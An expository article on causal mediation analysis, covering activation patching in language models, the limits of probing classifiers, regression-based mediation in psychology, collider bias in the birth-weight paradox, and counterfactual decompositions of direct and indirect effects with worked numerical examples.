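# Causal mediation analysis of neural network components

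## Components of a network as steps between input and output

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed it to study people. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, especially language models, which compute a probability for every possible next word of a text.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave the prompt "The nurse said that" to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and 3.1% to "he". After "The man said that", the probabilities were 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he". Changing one word of the input raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. The researchers want to know which of the many small computations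 between the noun and the pronoun carry this change, and how much of it each carries.

Which intermediate step led to an output can matter even when the output looks fine. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. An internal signal for toxicity may have led to the refusal, or the model may have refused merely because the request mentioned a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. A model that relies on the toxicity signal is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests.

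In this example, the reference input x is "The nurse said that" and the changed input x' is "The man said that". The outcome Y is a number computed from the model's output, here the ratio of the two pronoun probabilities.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this general design as standard for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

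A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We treat each of the four words here as one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers), and every later part of the model adds its output to the vector at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A later part can remove what an earlier part added only by adding its negative.

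The additions happen layer by layer; GPT-3, the successor of GPT-2, has 96 layers. Each layer begins with a set of attention heads, which work in parallel. Heads move information between positions, and they are the only components that do. For position i, a head computes

output at i = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · r(j) · W

where r(j) is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix that training has fixed. The weights a(i, j) are positive, sum to one, and depend on the text. At the word "that", a head might put most of its weight on "nurse" and so copy something about the nurse forward.

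The second half of the layer is a feed-forward block, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "neuron" for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function. Mueller and colleagues use it more loosely, for any single number in a layer's output. Two studies of "neurons" may therefore be about different objects.

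After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Since the stream is a sum, the scores are sums too, setting aside a step that rescales the stream. Ferrando and colleagues write them out with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector. A component's own term doesn't capture its full importance, because it leaves out the component's effects through every later component that takes in its output.

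We can infer a good deal about how the network processes the nurse and man prompts from its architecture alone. The prompts differ at the second position, and the prediction comes from the fourth. Feed-forward blocks never combine positions, so attention heads must move all the information about the difference to the fourth position, either directly or through "said". The stream at "The" is identical in both runs at every layer, because heads read only from the current position and earlier ones. An experiment is needed to find out which heads move the information, in which layers, and what the feed-forward blocks do to it before and after it moves.

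### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

The standard illustration of such an experiment comes from medicine. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013, originally 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease and may also strengthen or weaken the effect of the drug.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In the drug example, one path runs from drug to headache to aspirin to recovery, and a separate arrow runs directly from drug to recovery. A mediator is a variable on a path from the cause to the outcome, so the headache and the aspirin are both mediators.

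Suppose a doctor finds in patient records that those who took aspirin recovered less often. Aspirin might hinder recovery, or the sickest patients might have the most headaches and so take the most aspirin. To separate the two explanations, the doctor has to intervene and decide who takes aspirin, for instance by tossing a coin. Then nothing about the patients, including how sick they are, influences who takes it, and any difference in recovery beyond chance must come from the aspirin. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable X to a value x, rather than observing that it has that value.

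If the manufacturer can remove the side effect, it needs to know whether the drug would still work. A trial in which everyone takes the same dose of aspirin can't show this, since people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. The relevant outcome is what would happen if each patient took the drug with exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without the drug. The treatment is then present, while the mediator, aspirin, keeps the value it would have had without the treatment.

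The expression Y(x, M(x')) stands for the outcome under x when the mediator M has the value it takes under x'. If x is "no drug", x' is "drug" and M is the patient's aspirin intake, the manufacturer's question is about Y(x', M(x)), the outcome with the drug when aspirin intake is what it would be without the drug.

Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, this patient's four possible outcomes are these:

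| | Aspirin as without the drug | Aspirin as with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **No drug** | Y(x, M(x)): no recovery | Y(x, M(x')): no recovery |
| **Drug** | Y(x', M(x)): no recovery | Y(x', M(x')): recovery |

The cells Y(x, M(x)) and Y(x', M(x')) are ordinary situations in which the aspirin follows from the treatment, so they can be written as Y(x) and Y(x'). The two mixed cells do not occur by themselves. The formal definitions of direct and indirect effects, which date from 1992 onwards, are differences between cells of this table. This patient's case suggests a difficulty with those definitions, because neither the drug nor the extra aspirin does anything alone, but together they bring recovery.

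Nobody can fill in the whole table for a real patient. A doctor can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl credits the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland with this observation.

### The computation as a causal graph

A neural network removes that obstacle. Vig and colleagues compare a neuron to the aspirin because the input influences the neuron, which then influences the output. They treat the network as a causal graph in which the input is an ancestor of every node and the output is a descendant of every node. Each arrow in the graph is a calculation written in the code, so researchers don't have to argue for it as they would in medicine. They can also run the same prompt through the model as often as they like, read any value along the way, and change it before the calculation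 continues.

So Y(x, M(x')) becomes something one can simply compute. Let M be the output of one attention head at the word "that".

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that" as far as that head, and put the stored output in place of the one the head has just produced.
3. Let the later layers do their work on the altered residual stream, and compute the ratio of "he" to "she" at the end.

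If the ratio moves from 0.14 towards 13.1, the head mediates some of the change. If it stays at 0.14, swapping this head alone does not affect the outcome on the nurse prompt. Y(x', M(x)) is computed the same way, with the two prompts reversed. Researchers now call this procedure activation patching.

Mueller and colleagues write that a mediator can be a single neuron, an attention head, the full output of a layer, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. They care about the choice because the full graph of a network explains its output completely but is far too large for anyone to understand, so researchers look for a smaller graph that keeps the parts that matter. Researchers can test single neurons one after another, but groups are harder because n neurons form 2^n possible groups. To test directions, they first need a separate tool to find candidates.

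The question becomes trivial if the mediator M is the entire residual stream, at every position, after some layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. Replacing M with the stream from "The man said that" therefore makes the rest of the run identical to the run on "The man said that", so Y(x, M(x')) equals Y(x') exactly. The whole effect passes through M, but this is true at every layer boundary and so gives no information about how the model processes "nurse".

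Smaller mediators are more informative, but they lie on one another's causal paths, a complication that the aspirin example does not show. A head in the third layer adds to the residual stream, from which neurons in the fifth layer take their input, so the effect of patching the head includes any effect the change has through those neurons. The effects of separate components can therefore count the same path twice, and their sum need not equal the total effect.

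### Why finding information is not enough

Before interventions became common, researchers often looked inside language models with probing classifiers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method. Researchers run a model on many sentences, store its activations at some layer, and label each sentence with a property, such as the tense of its main verb. They then train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about that property.

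A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. Belinkov points out that the probe's training never involves the task the model was built for. The training uses the model's activations but not its predictions. In terms of the aspirin case, probing involves observation but no intervention.

In the nurse prompt, the residual stream at "nurse" may well still hold plenty of information about the noun after the last layer, and a probe could read it. But no component reads from that position any more, and the prediction after "that" comes from the stream at "that". The information the probe finds at "nurse" therefore has no effect on the choice between "he" and "she". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls such information "leftover".

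*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that probes can detect a property that is of no use for a model's task. The study trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the tense of new sentences from these models with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at most two points higher for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When models trained on the ordinary data started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. These were small models of an older design, but the argument does not depend on the architecture.

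*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests the same gap by intervening in a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study trained no new language model but examined a probe that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma's activations. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, to remove chosen directions while Gemma judged statements. Removing 16 directions that affected both the probe and Gemma's answer flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing an equally large set that affected only the probe flipped 6%, and removing random directions flipped 1%.

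The result deserves some caution because the shared directions were chosen partly for their estimated influence on the same answer that was then measured, so a larger effect was to be expected. When the directions were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The result still shows that a direction's weight in the probe is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answer.

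The opposite mismatch also occurs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a transformer to count black shapes in simple images. This kind of transformer treats each image patch as a position and gathers its answer at one extra position. In the final layers, probes at the shapes' positions read the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those positions had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but moving the activation of a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's count from one to two, even though the image still contained only one shape. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information out of the shapes' positions in the middle layers and has finished by the final layers.

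A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a component does nothing. Huang and Chang also warn that when a patch changes the count, it shows that something at that position matters, but this could be either the count itself or an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute it.

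## Mediation by regression in psychology and epidemiology, from 1986

Psychologists can't randomly assign people a level of self-confidence, so they have mostly measured mediators like this one and estimated indirect effects by regression, which fits an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. Each variable's weight, called its coefficient, is the average difference in the outcome associated with a one-unit difference in that variable, among people who are alike on the other variables in the equation.

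Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, set out what became the standard procedure for testing mediation by regression. They wrote partly because researchers were confusing moderators with mediators. One article they found used both terms for the same variable within a single paragraph. A moderator changes the size or direction of an effect. For example, in one experiment they discuss, noise harmed people's performance on a task only when it came at unpredictable moments. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect.

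### Three regressions

Suppose a school coaches a random half of its students, measures every student's confidence, and later records an exam score. The researcher estimates three equations, in which coaching is 1 for coached students and 0 for the rest:

confidence = constant + a · coaching

exam score = constant + c · coaching

exam score = constant + c' · coaching + b · confidence

Suppose a = 3, c = 7, b = 2 and c' = 1. Coached students are 3 points more confident than uncoached students and score 7 points higher on the exam. Among students with the same coaching status, each extra point of confidence is associated with 2 more exam points. Among equally confident students, coaching is associated with only 1 more exam point.

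Baron and Kenny required that a, b and c all differ significantly from zero and that c' be smaller than c. If c' is zero, mediation is perfect. They did not expect this often in psychology, where most things have several causes, so they suggested looking for mediators that make c' substantially smaller than c. They took a nonzero c' as a sign of further mediators.

The indirect effect can be computed as the product of coefficients, a · b = 3 · 2 = 6, or as the difference of coefficients, c − c' = 7 − 1 = 6. In ordinary linear regression the two are exactly equal, provided all three equations are fitted to the same people, because substituting the first equation into the third gives coaching a total coefficient of c' + ab, which must equal c. On this reading, 6 of the 7 exam points pass through confidence.

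### From the Sobel test to the bootstrap

The product of two estimates is itself uncertain. The sociologist Michael Sobel gave an approximate standard error for it in 1982:

standard error of ab = √(b² · sₐ² + a² · s_b²)

where sₐ and s_b are the standard errors of a and b. If sₐ is 1 and s_b is 0.5, the result is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. The indirect effect of 6 is then 2.4 standard errors from zero, beyond the usual threshold of 1.96.

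Baron and Kenny included this test, but many researchers declared full mediation whenever c was significant and c' was not, without testing the indirect effect. This is unsafe because coaching and confidence are correlated, which makes the third equation's estimates of their coefficients less precise. The coefficient of coaching can therefore lose its significance without getting smaller. Baron and Kenny had warned of this and told readers to look at the size of the coefficients as well as their significance.

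The Sobel test assumes that estimates of ab would follow a symmetric bell curve over repeated studies, but the product of the estimates of a and b usually has a skewed distribution, especially in small samples. Researchers therefore moved to the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the actual participants, allowing repeats, and estimates ab again. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the range excludes zero, the researcher calls the indirect effect significant.

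Methodologists also dropped the requirement that the total effect, c, differ from zero, because effects along two paths can cancel. More intelligent workers on an assembly line may notice more errors but also get more bored, and boredom leads to errors. Intelligence could then have two sizeable indirect effects on errors but no total effect. By 2019 Kenny himself accepted that mediation can exist without a significant total effect.

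All of these changes concern chance variation. A bootstrap interval can comfortably exclude zero even if confidence has no effect on exam scores.

### Other explanations of the same coefficients

Baron and Kenny explicitly assume that researchers measure the mediator without error and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. The first assumption rarely holds for a questionnaire. If half of the variation in measured confidence within each group is noise, the estimate of b falls from 2 to 1. The estimate of a stays at 3, so the apparent indirect effect falls from 6 to 3 and the apparent direct effect rises from 1 to 4. A remaining direct effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that there is another mediator, and Ledermann and colleagues (2025) were still examining what a significant direct effect can mean.

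A third assumption is missing from their list. Mediator and outcome must not share causes that the researcher has left out.

Suppose that confidence has no effect on exam scores, and that all 7 points come directly from coaching. Students also differ in ability, which nobody has measured. Each unit of ability adds 1 point to confidence and 4 to the exam score, and other influences on confidence vary as much as ability does. The third regression still gives b = 2 and c' = 1. Coaching adds 3 points of confidence, so a coached student who is only as confident as an uncoached one must have less ability or less of the other influences on confidence. On average, ability accounts for half of the 3-point difference, so the coached student has 1.5 fewer units of ability and loses 6 exam points as a result. Comparing equally confident students therefore shows only 1 of the 7 points that coaching adds.

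Randomly assigning coaching doesn't help here. It guarantees that coached and uncoached students have the same average ability, which makes a and c trustworthy. But nobody randomised confidence, and comparing students with equal confidence undoes that balance.

The hidden cause may also be another mediator. Coaching might lead students to study longer, which raises both their confidence and their scores. If the regression omits study time, it wrongly attributes the effect of study time to confidence. According to the methods blog Data Colada, this bias affects virtually every published mediation analysis. Measuring study time solves the problem if all effects are linear and the same for everyone, because the researcher can then multiply the coefficients along each path. Otherwise, it may be impossible to estimate the effect through confidence even with perfect data on study time, because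 coaching changes study time.

An obvious remedy is to randomise the mediator too. Researchers can randomly assign coaching in one experiment and measure confidence, then randomly assign something that raises confidence, such as praise, in a second and measure exam scores. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) call experiments a step in the right direction but argue that they don't remove every threat to mediation claims. Praise may also improve students' mood or effort, in which case the second experiment measures the combined effect of these changes.

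When people differ, multiplying the average of a by the average of b can misstate the indirect effect, even if both experiments go perfectly. Suppose coaching raises confidence by 6 points in half of the students, but confidence doesn't affect their exam scores. In the other half, coaching doesn't raise confidence, though each extra point of confidence would raise their scores by 4 points. The average of a is 3 and the average of b is 2, so the product is again 6, even though the indirect effect is zero for every student.

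The basic recipe also assumes that an extra point of confidence raises exam scores by the same amount with and without coaching. It might instead add 4 exam points for coached students, who have learned techniques that take some nerve to use, and nothing for the others. If the groups are equal in size and in spread of confidence, the regression averages the two effects and gives b = 2. The estimated indirect effect is then 3 × 2 = 6 exam points, although raising uncoached students' confidence by 3 points would not change their scores, and lowering coached students' confidence by 3 points would reduce theirs by 12. Baron and Kenny showed how to combine mediation and moderation in a longer analysis, but their three equations have no interaction term. A researcher who adds one no longer has a single indirect effect to report, and the counterfactual definitions of 1992 onwards give the two effects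 separate names.

### Sequence and direction

Mediation takes time, but many studies measure the cause, mediator and outcome in a single survey. Maxwell and Cole (2007) showed that such cross-sectional data give accurate estimates of effects over time only under narrow conditions.

Suppose that support from friends on one day raises a person's confidence the next day by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of support. If support varies at random from day to day, a one-day survey will show no correlation between support and confidence, because today's confidence depends on yesterday's support. If the daily effect is still 0.1 but support and confidence are both stable, with 0.9 of each day's level carrying over to the next, the correlation in a one-day survey settles at (0.9 · 0.1) / (1 − 0.9 · 0.9), or about 0.47.

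A single survey can't show which variable comes first, either. Support might raise confidence and so improve performance, or confident people might attract support and so perform better. With three variables and an arrow between every pair, either model reproduces the observed correlations perfectly. Some researchers fit both models and prefer the one with the larger indirect effect, but this can't show which model is right, because each estimate assumes that its own model's arrows point the right way.

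This is common in more elaborate models too. PROCESS, a popular software tool for mediation and moderation, offered 58 ready-made models in 2022. For 86% of them, at least one other model in the set would fit any data equally well, and the 58 models formed only 17 groups distinguishable from data.

Measuring the variables in order rules out some reverse causation, since tomorrow's confidence can't cause today's support, but yesterday's confidence could still have caused both. Baron and Kenny describe a stronger solution, which they credit to Smith (1982). The researcher manipulates one variable that should affect only the mediator and another that should affect only the outcome, and can then estimate the influence in each direction. The method depends on finding two manipulations that are this selective.

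### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists had the same difficulty with an even simpler-looking method, which estimates a direct effect by comparing exposed and unexposed people with the same value of the mediator. Cole and Hernán (2002) used causal graphs and a partly hypothetical example from the Physicians' Health Study to explain why this can fail. The comparison requires that no unmeasured variable influence both the exposure and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. Cole and Hernán recommended that researchers collect data on possible shared causes of the mediator and the outcome, and state the second assumption openly.

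The best-known failure concerns smoking in pregnancy. Smokers' babies are more likely to be light at birth and more likely to die. But among light babies, the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy found lower mortality when the mother smoked. *Causation, Collision, and Confusion* gives his rates as 114 deaths per 1,000 for smokers' light babies and 218 for non-smokers'. The smokers' light babies also had about half the rate of birth defects, 72 per 1,000 compared with 147. Yerushalmy took these results as evidence against the view that smoking interferes with fetal development.

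The pattern also appears outside his sample. In US data for 1991, light babies of smokers died at 0.79 times the rate of light babies of non-smokers. Above about 3,000 grams, smokers' babies die at a higher rate, according to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*. The paper lists the same crossover between twins and single babies, and between babies of mothers with and without high blood pressure.

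*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an explanation from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If the mother of an underweight baby smokes, smoking is probably the cause. If she doesn't, the cause must be something else, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, which are far more dangerous. Birth weight is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Among babies with the same value of a collider, the absence of one cause makes the others more likely.

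Invented figures for 10,000 babies whose mothers smoke and 10,000 whose mothers don't show how strong this effect can be. In each group, 200 babies have a serious defect, all 200 are light, and 30% of them die. Among the other babies, 1% die if the mother doesn't smoke and 2% if she does, whatever their weight.

| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| **Light, with defect** | 60 deaths among 200 | 60 deaths among 200 |
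| **Light, no defect** | 3 deaths among 300 | 16 deaths among 800 |
| **Heavier** | 95 deaths among 9,500 | 180 deaths among 9,000 |
| **All light babies** | 63 among 500 (126 per 1,000) | 76 among 1,000 (76 per 1,000) |
| **All babies** | 158 among 10,000 | 256 among 10,000 |

Smoking causes 98 extra deaths in this table and protects no baby. Yet after adjusting for birth weight alone, it appears to prevent 50 deaths per 1,000 light babies. The smokers' column has 500 more light babies, most of them healthy, so the dangerous cases make up a smaller share of that group. Separating babies with and without defects removes the false benefit. Low weight itself causes no deaths here, so all of smoking's harm is direct, and the adjusted comparison among light babies has the wrong sign. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that such an estimate isn't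 a causal effect for any population, including the one that supplied the data.

A weaker hidden cause would produce a smaller bias than the one in the table, where a defect makes a baby thirty times as likely to die as a non-smoker's baby without one. Obesity can also appear to prolong life among people who already have a disease such as diabetes. According to *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, the same mechanism explains only part of that pattern.

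Some researchers explain the birth-weight paradox and its counterpart for early births differently. They object to the usual death rate at a given week of pregnancy, which divides deaths by the number of babies born that week. If deaths are divided by the number of fetuses still in the womb, the curves for high-risk and low-risk pregnancies no longer cross. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing to the birth rate, which rises earlier in pregnancy in high-risk groups. The two explanations could both be true, since babies born early are also a selected group.

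Researchers still faced the problem in 2025. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* is about preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that often leads doctors to deliver the baby early. Standard analyses suggest that preeclampsia directly protects the baby and harms it only through early birth.

### Defences, audits and guidelines

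Defenders of mediation by regression mostly concede that a fitted model can't establish causal order. They treat the model as one explanation that the data allow, and rely on the study's design to support the causal order. They recommend measuring the variables at different times, adjusting for likely shared causes of the mediator and outcome, and randomising the mediator where possible.

They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result away. In the coaching example, we imagined that ability accounts for the entire indirect effect. If the school finds from old test results that ability is much more weakly linked to confidence and exam scores than we imagined, ability alone can't explain all 6 points. Sensitivity analysis is a reasonable answer to concerns about confounding, provided researchers do it.

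Reviews of published work suggest that most mediation studies skip even the simpler precautions. Fiedler and colleagues (2018) examined psychology articles from 2015 and found that only a minority of those that used mediation analysis argued in advance for the proposed causal chain. Stuart and colleagues (2021) reviewed 206 articles from leading psychology and psychiatry journals, published between 2013 and 2018. Only about a fifth measured exposure, mediator and outcome in that order. Fewer than half controlled for confounding of the links to or from the mediator, and almost none discussed the assumptions behind their method.

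In 2021 an international group published AGReMA, a guideline for reporting mediation analyses of trials and observational studies. It has 25 items, and a nine-item short version for articles in which mediation is secondary. Authors should state the effects they want to estimate, the causal model they assume, and the assumptions needed to interpret the estimates, and should report any sensitivity analyses. The Baron and Kenny recipe required none of this beyond its two assumptions. A study can follow AGReMA completely and still have a badly confounded mediator, but readers can see what the authors assumed. Both audits cover articles published before the guideline, so they can't show whether it has changed practice.

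## Counterfactual definitions of direct and indirect effects, 1992 to 2014

Regression gives a single indirect effect, ab, only if the model is linear and has no interaction. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, defined direct and indirect effects without a regression model. They compared counterfactual outcomes, which are the outcomes the same person would have under different combinations of treatment and mediator, including combinations that never occur in practice. The definitions apply whatever equation connects the variables, even if it is unknown.

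Pearl published closely related definitions in 2001. A year earlier, in his book *Causality*, he had treated the indirect effect as having no operational meaning, because holding variables constant cannot isolate it.

### Four outcomes for one patient

Take the drug and the aspirin again, this time with numbers. A patient takes one aspirin tablet when on the drug and none otherwise. Two equations give the patient's aspirin intake M and recovery score Y, where x is 0 without the drug and 1 with it:

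M = x

Y = x + M + 2xM

The drug alone adds 1 point to the score and a tablet alone adds 1 point. Taken together, they add 2 further points. With 0 as the reference value x and 1 as the changed value x', the four outcomes are these:

| | Aspirin as without the drug (none) | Aspirin as with the drug (one tablet) |
|---|---|---|
| **No drug** | Y(x, M(x)) = 0 | Y(x, M(x')) = 1 |
| **Drug** | Y(x', M(x)) = 1 | Y(x', M(x')) = 4 |

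Each effect is a difference between two of these cells.

| Effect | What changes | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | The patient gets the drug, and aspirin intake follows | Y(x') − Y(x) | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | The patient gets the drug, but aspirin stays as it was without the drug | Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | The patient gets no drug, but takes as much aspirin as with the drug | Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
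| Total indirect effect (TIE) | The patient is on the drug throughout, and aspirin rises from its level without the drug to its level with it | Y(x') − Y(x', M(x)) | 4 − 1 = 3 |

The NIE and the TIE differ because an aspirin tablet does more for a patient who is on the drug. A researcher could therefore truthfully say that either 25% or 75% of the drug's effect passes through aspirin. A doctor who wants to know what the extra aspirin would do for this patient without the drug needs the NIE, which is 1 point. The TIE is the 3 of the 4 points that the patient would lose if the manufacturer removed the headaches and the patient therefore stopped taking aspirin.

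In Pearl's extreme example, an imaginary patient recovers only with both the drug and aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect and the total indirect effect are 1, but the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are 0.

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so its indirect effect is protective. The total effect depends on how likely a group of women is to become pregnant. Pearl regards the direct effect, however, as a stable biological relationship that should carry over from one society to another.

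### One fixed value or each patient's own

The controlled direct effect (CDE) fixes the mediator at one value m for everybody:

CDE(m) = Y(x', m) − Y(x, m)

In the example, the CDE is 1 + 2m. It is 1 if the doctor allows no aspirin and 3 if the doctor gives every patient one tablet, so a CDE means little unless the researcher also reports m.

The NDE is calculated with each patient's aspirin intake held at what it would have been without the drug. Suppose a second patient has the same recovery equation but takes one tablet a day for a bad back, and another when on the drug, so that M = 1 + x. The two patients have the same CDE for any m. But the NDE is 1 for the patient who normally takes no aspirin and 3 for the patient with the bad back, because the drug combines with the tablet this patient already takes. The average NDE is 2. For a single patient, the NDE is the CDE at that patient's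 reference value, M(x).

Pearl describes the controlled effect as prescriptive and the natural effect as descriptive. A hospital planning to ban aspirin, or to give everyone the same dose, needs a controlled effect. The manufacturer planning to remove the drug's side effect needs the natural effect, because removing the headaches that the drug causes is different from eliminating all headaches.

Discrimination law also needs the natural version. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. Let x be male, x' female, Y the hiring decision and M the applicant's qualifications. "Everything else" means this applicant's own qualifications, not a standard set. The NDE is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated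 men's applications as though women had sent them. The NIE is the expected change if employers still treated the applicants as men, but the men had women's qualifications. If the law forbade employers to ask about sex, and nothing else in the application revealed it, any remaining preference would be an indirect effect.

There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding aspirin constant blocks the path through aspirin, but the direct arrow from drug to recovery has no variable on it that could be held constant to block it. The NIE avoids this problem by withholding the drug and changing only the aspirin.

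In a neural network, holding a neuron at zero on every prompt gives a controlled direct effect, while holding it at its value on each reference prompt gives a natural direct effect. Vig and colleagues consider natural effects crucial for studying internal components, and note that Zhao and Hastie had applied mediation analysis to black-box models in 2019 using only total and controlled direct effects. In studies of people, estimating average natural effects requires an extra assumption, which statisticians call cross-world independence because it links the mediator under one treatment to the outcome under another.

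### When the parts add up

To split the total effect, subtract the mixed outcome Y(x', M(x)) and add it back:

TE = Y(x') − Y(x)

TE = [Y(x') − Y(x', M(x))] + [Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x)]

TE = TIE + NDE

For the patient who normally takes no aspirin, this is 3 + 1 = 4. Apart from arithmetic, the derivation assumes only that Y(x) equals Y(x, M(x)), meaning that giving patients exactly the aspirin they would have taken anyway does not change their outcome. So TE = NDE + TIE holds for every patient and every network, however non-linear.

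We can also split the total effect using the other mixed outcome, Y(x, M(x')). The total effect is then the NIE plus Y(x') − Y(x, M(x')), which Robins and Greenland named the total direct effect. In the example, the NIE is 1 and the total direct effect is 3, so the total effect is 4.

The NDE and the NIE, however, add up to only 2. The missing 2 points are the interaction:

interaction = TIE − NIE = Y(x') − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x)

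Here it is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Replacing the TIE in the identity with NIE + interaction gives

TE = NDE + NIE + interaction

The total effect therefore equals NDE + NIE only when the interaction is zero. The interaction can also be negative. If either the drug or the aspirin alone is enough for a full recovery, then the NDE, the NIE and the TE are all 1 and the interaction is −1. The TIE is 0, because a patient on the drug recovers fully without the aspirin. A researcher who measured only the TIE would conclude that the aspirin has no effect.

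In a linear model without an interaction term, the NDE equals the CDE at every value of the mediator, and the NIE equals the TIE. If M = ax and Y = c'x + bM, then raising x from 0 to 1 gives a direct effect of c' and an indirect effect of ab. In the first coaching example, the direct effect is 1 exam point and the indirect effect is 6, out of a total of 7.

In the later coaching example, where confidence helped only the coached students, the NIE is 0 and the TIE is 12, but the regression's estimate is 6.

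Pearl expresses the same relation without a separate name for the TIE. He considers the reverse change, from x' back to x. Its natural indirect effect (NIE) is Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x'), which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example, the negative of the TIE. He proves that the total effect equals the NDE minus the NIE of the reverse change, here 1 − (−3) = 4. Pearl admits that the subtraction looks strange, but in a linear model reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the usual sum of the NDE and the NIE.

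### VanderWeele's three and four parts

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, counted the interaction separately instead of including it in the direct or indirect effect. He called it the mediated interaction because it arises only if the treatment changes the mediator. For the patient who normally takes no aspirin, the three parts are an NDE of 1, an NIE of 1 and a mediated interaction of 2.

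In 2014 VanderWeele divided the NDE as well. The patient with the bad back has an NDE of 3 points. The drug would add 1 of them even if the patient took no aspirin. The other 2 come from combining the drug with the tablet the patient would take without it. VanderWeele called these 2 points the reference interaction. They require aspirin, but they are not mediation, because the drug did not cause the patient to take that tablet.

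*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives general formulas for the four parts, using an arbitrary level m* of the mediator as the baseline. In terms of the effects above, the reference interaction is NDE − CDE(m*), and the mediated interaction is TIE − NIE. With no aspirin as the baseline, the two patients compare as follows:

| Part | Due to | Normally takes no aspirin | Normally takes one tablet |
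|---|---|---|---|
| CDE(0) | Neither mediation nor interaction | 1 | 1 |
| Reference interaction | Interaction only | 0 | 2 |
| Mediated interaction | Both | 2 | 2 |
| NIE | Mediation only | 1 | 1 |
| **Total effect** | | 4 | 6 |

The choice of baseline can change the CDE and the reference interaction, but not the other two parts. With one tablet as the baseline, the patient who normally takes none has a CDE of 3 and a reference interaction of −2. Percentages of the total make little sense when some parts are negative.

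The four parts also have simple expressions in a regression with an interaction term. Suppose the equations are

M = β₀ + β₁x

Y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂M + θ₃xM

With a baseline of zero, the CDE is θ₁, the reference interaction is θ₃β₀, the mediated interaction is θ₃β₁, and the NIE is θ₂β₁. If θ₃ is zero, both interactions are zero and the NIE is Baron and Kenny's product of coefficients. The expressions describe causal effects only if the equations are correct and there is no confounding.

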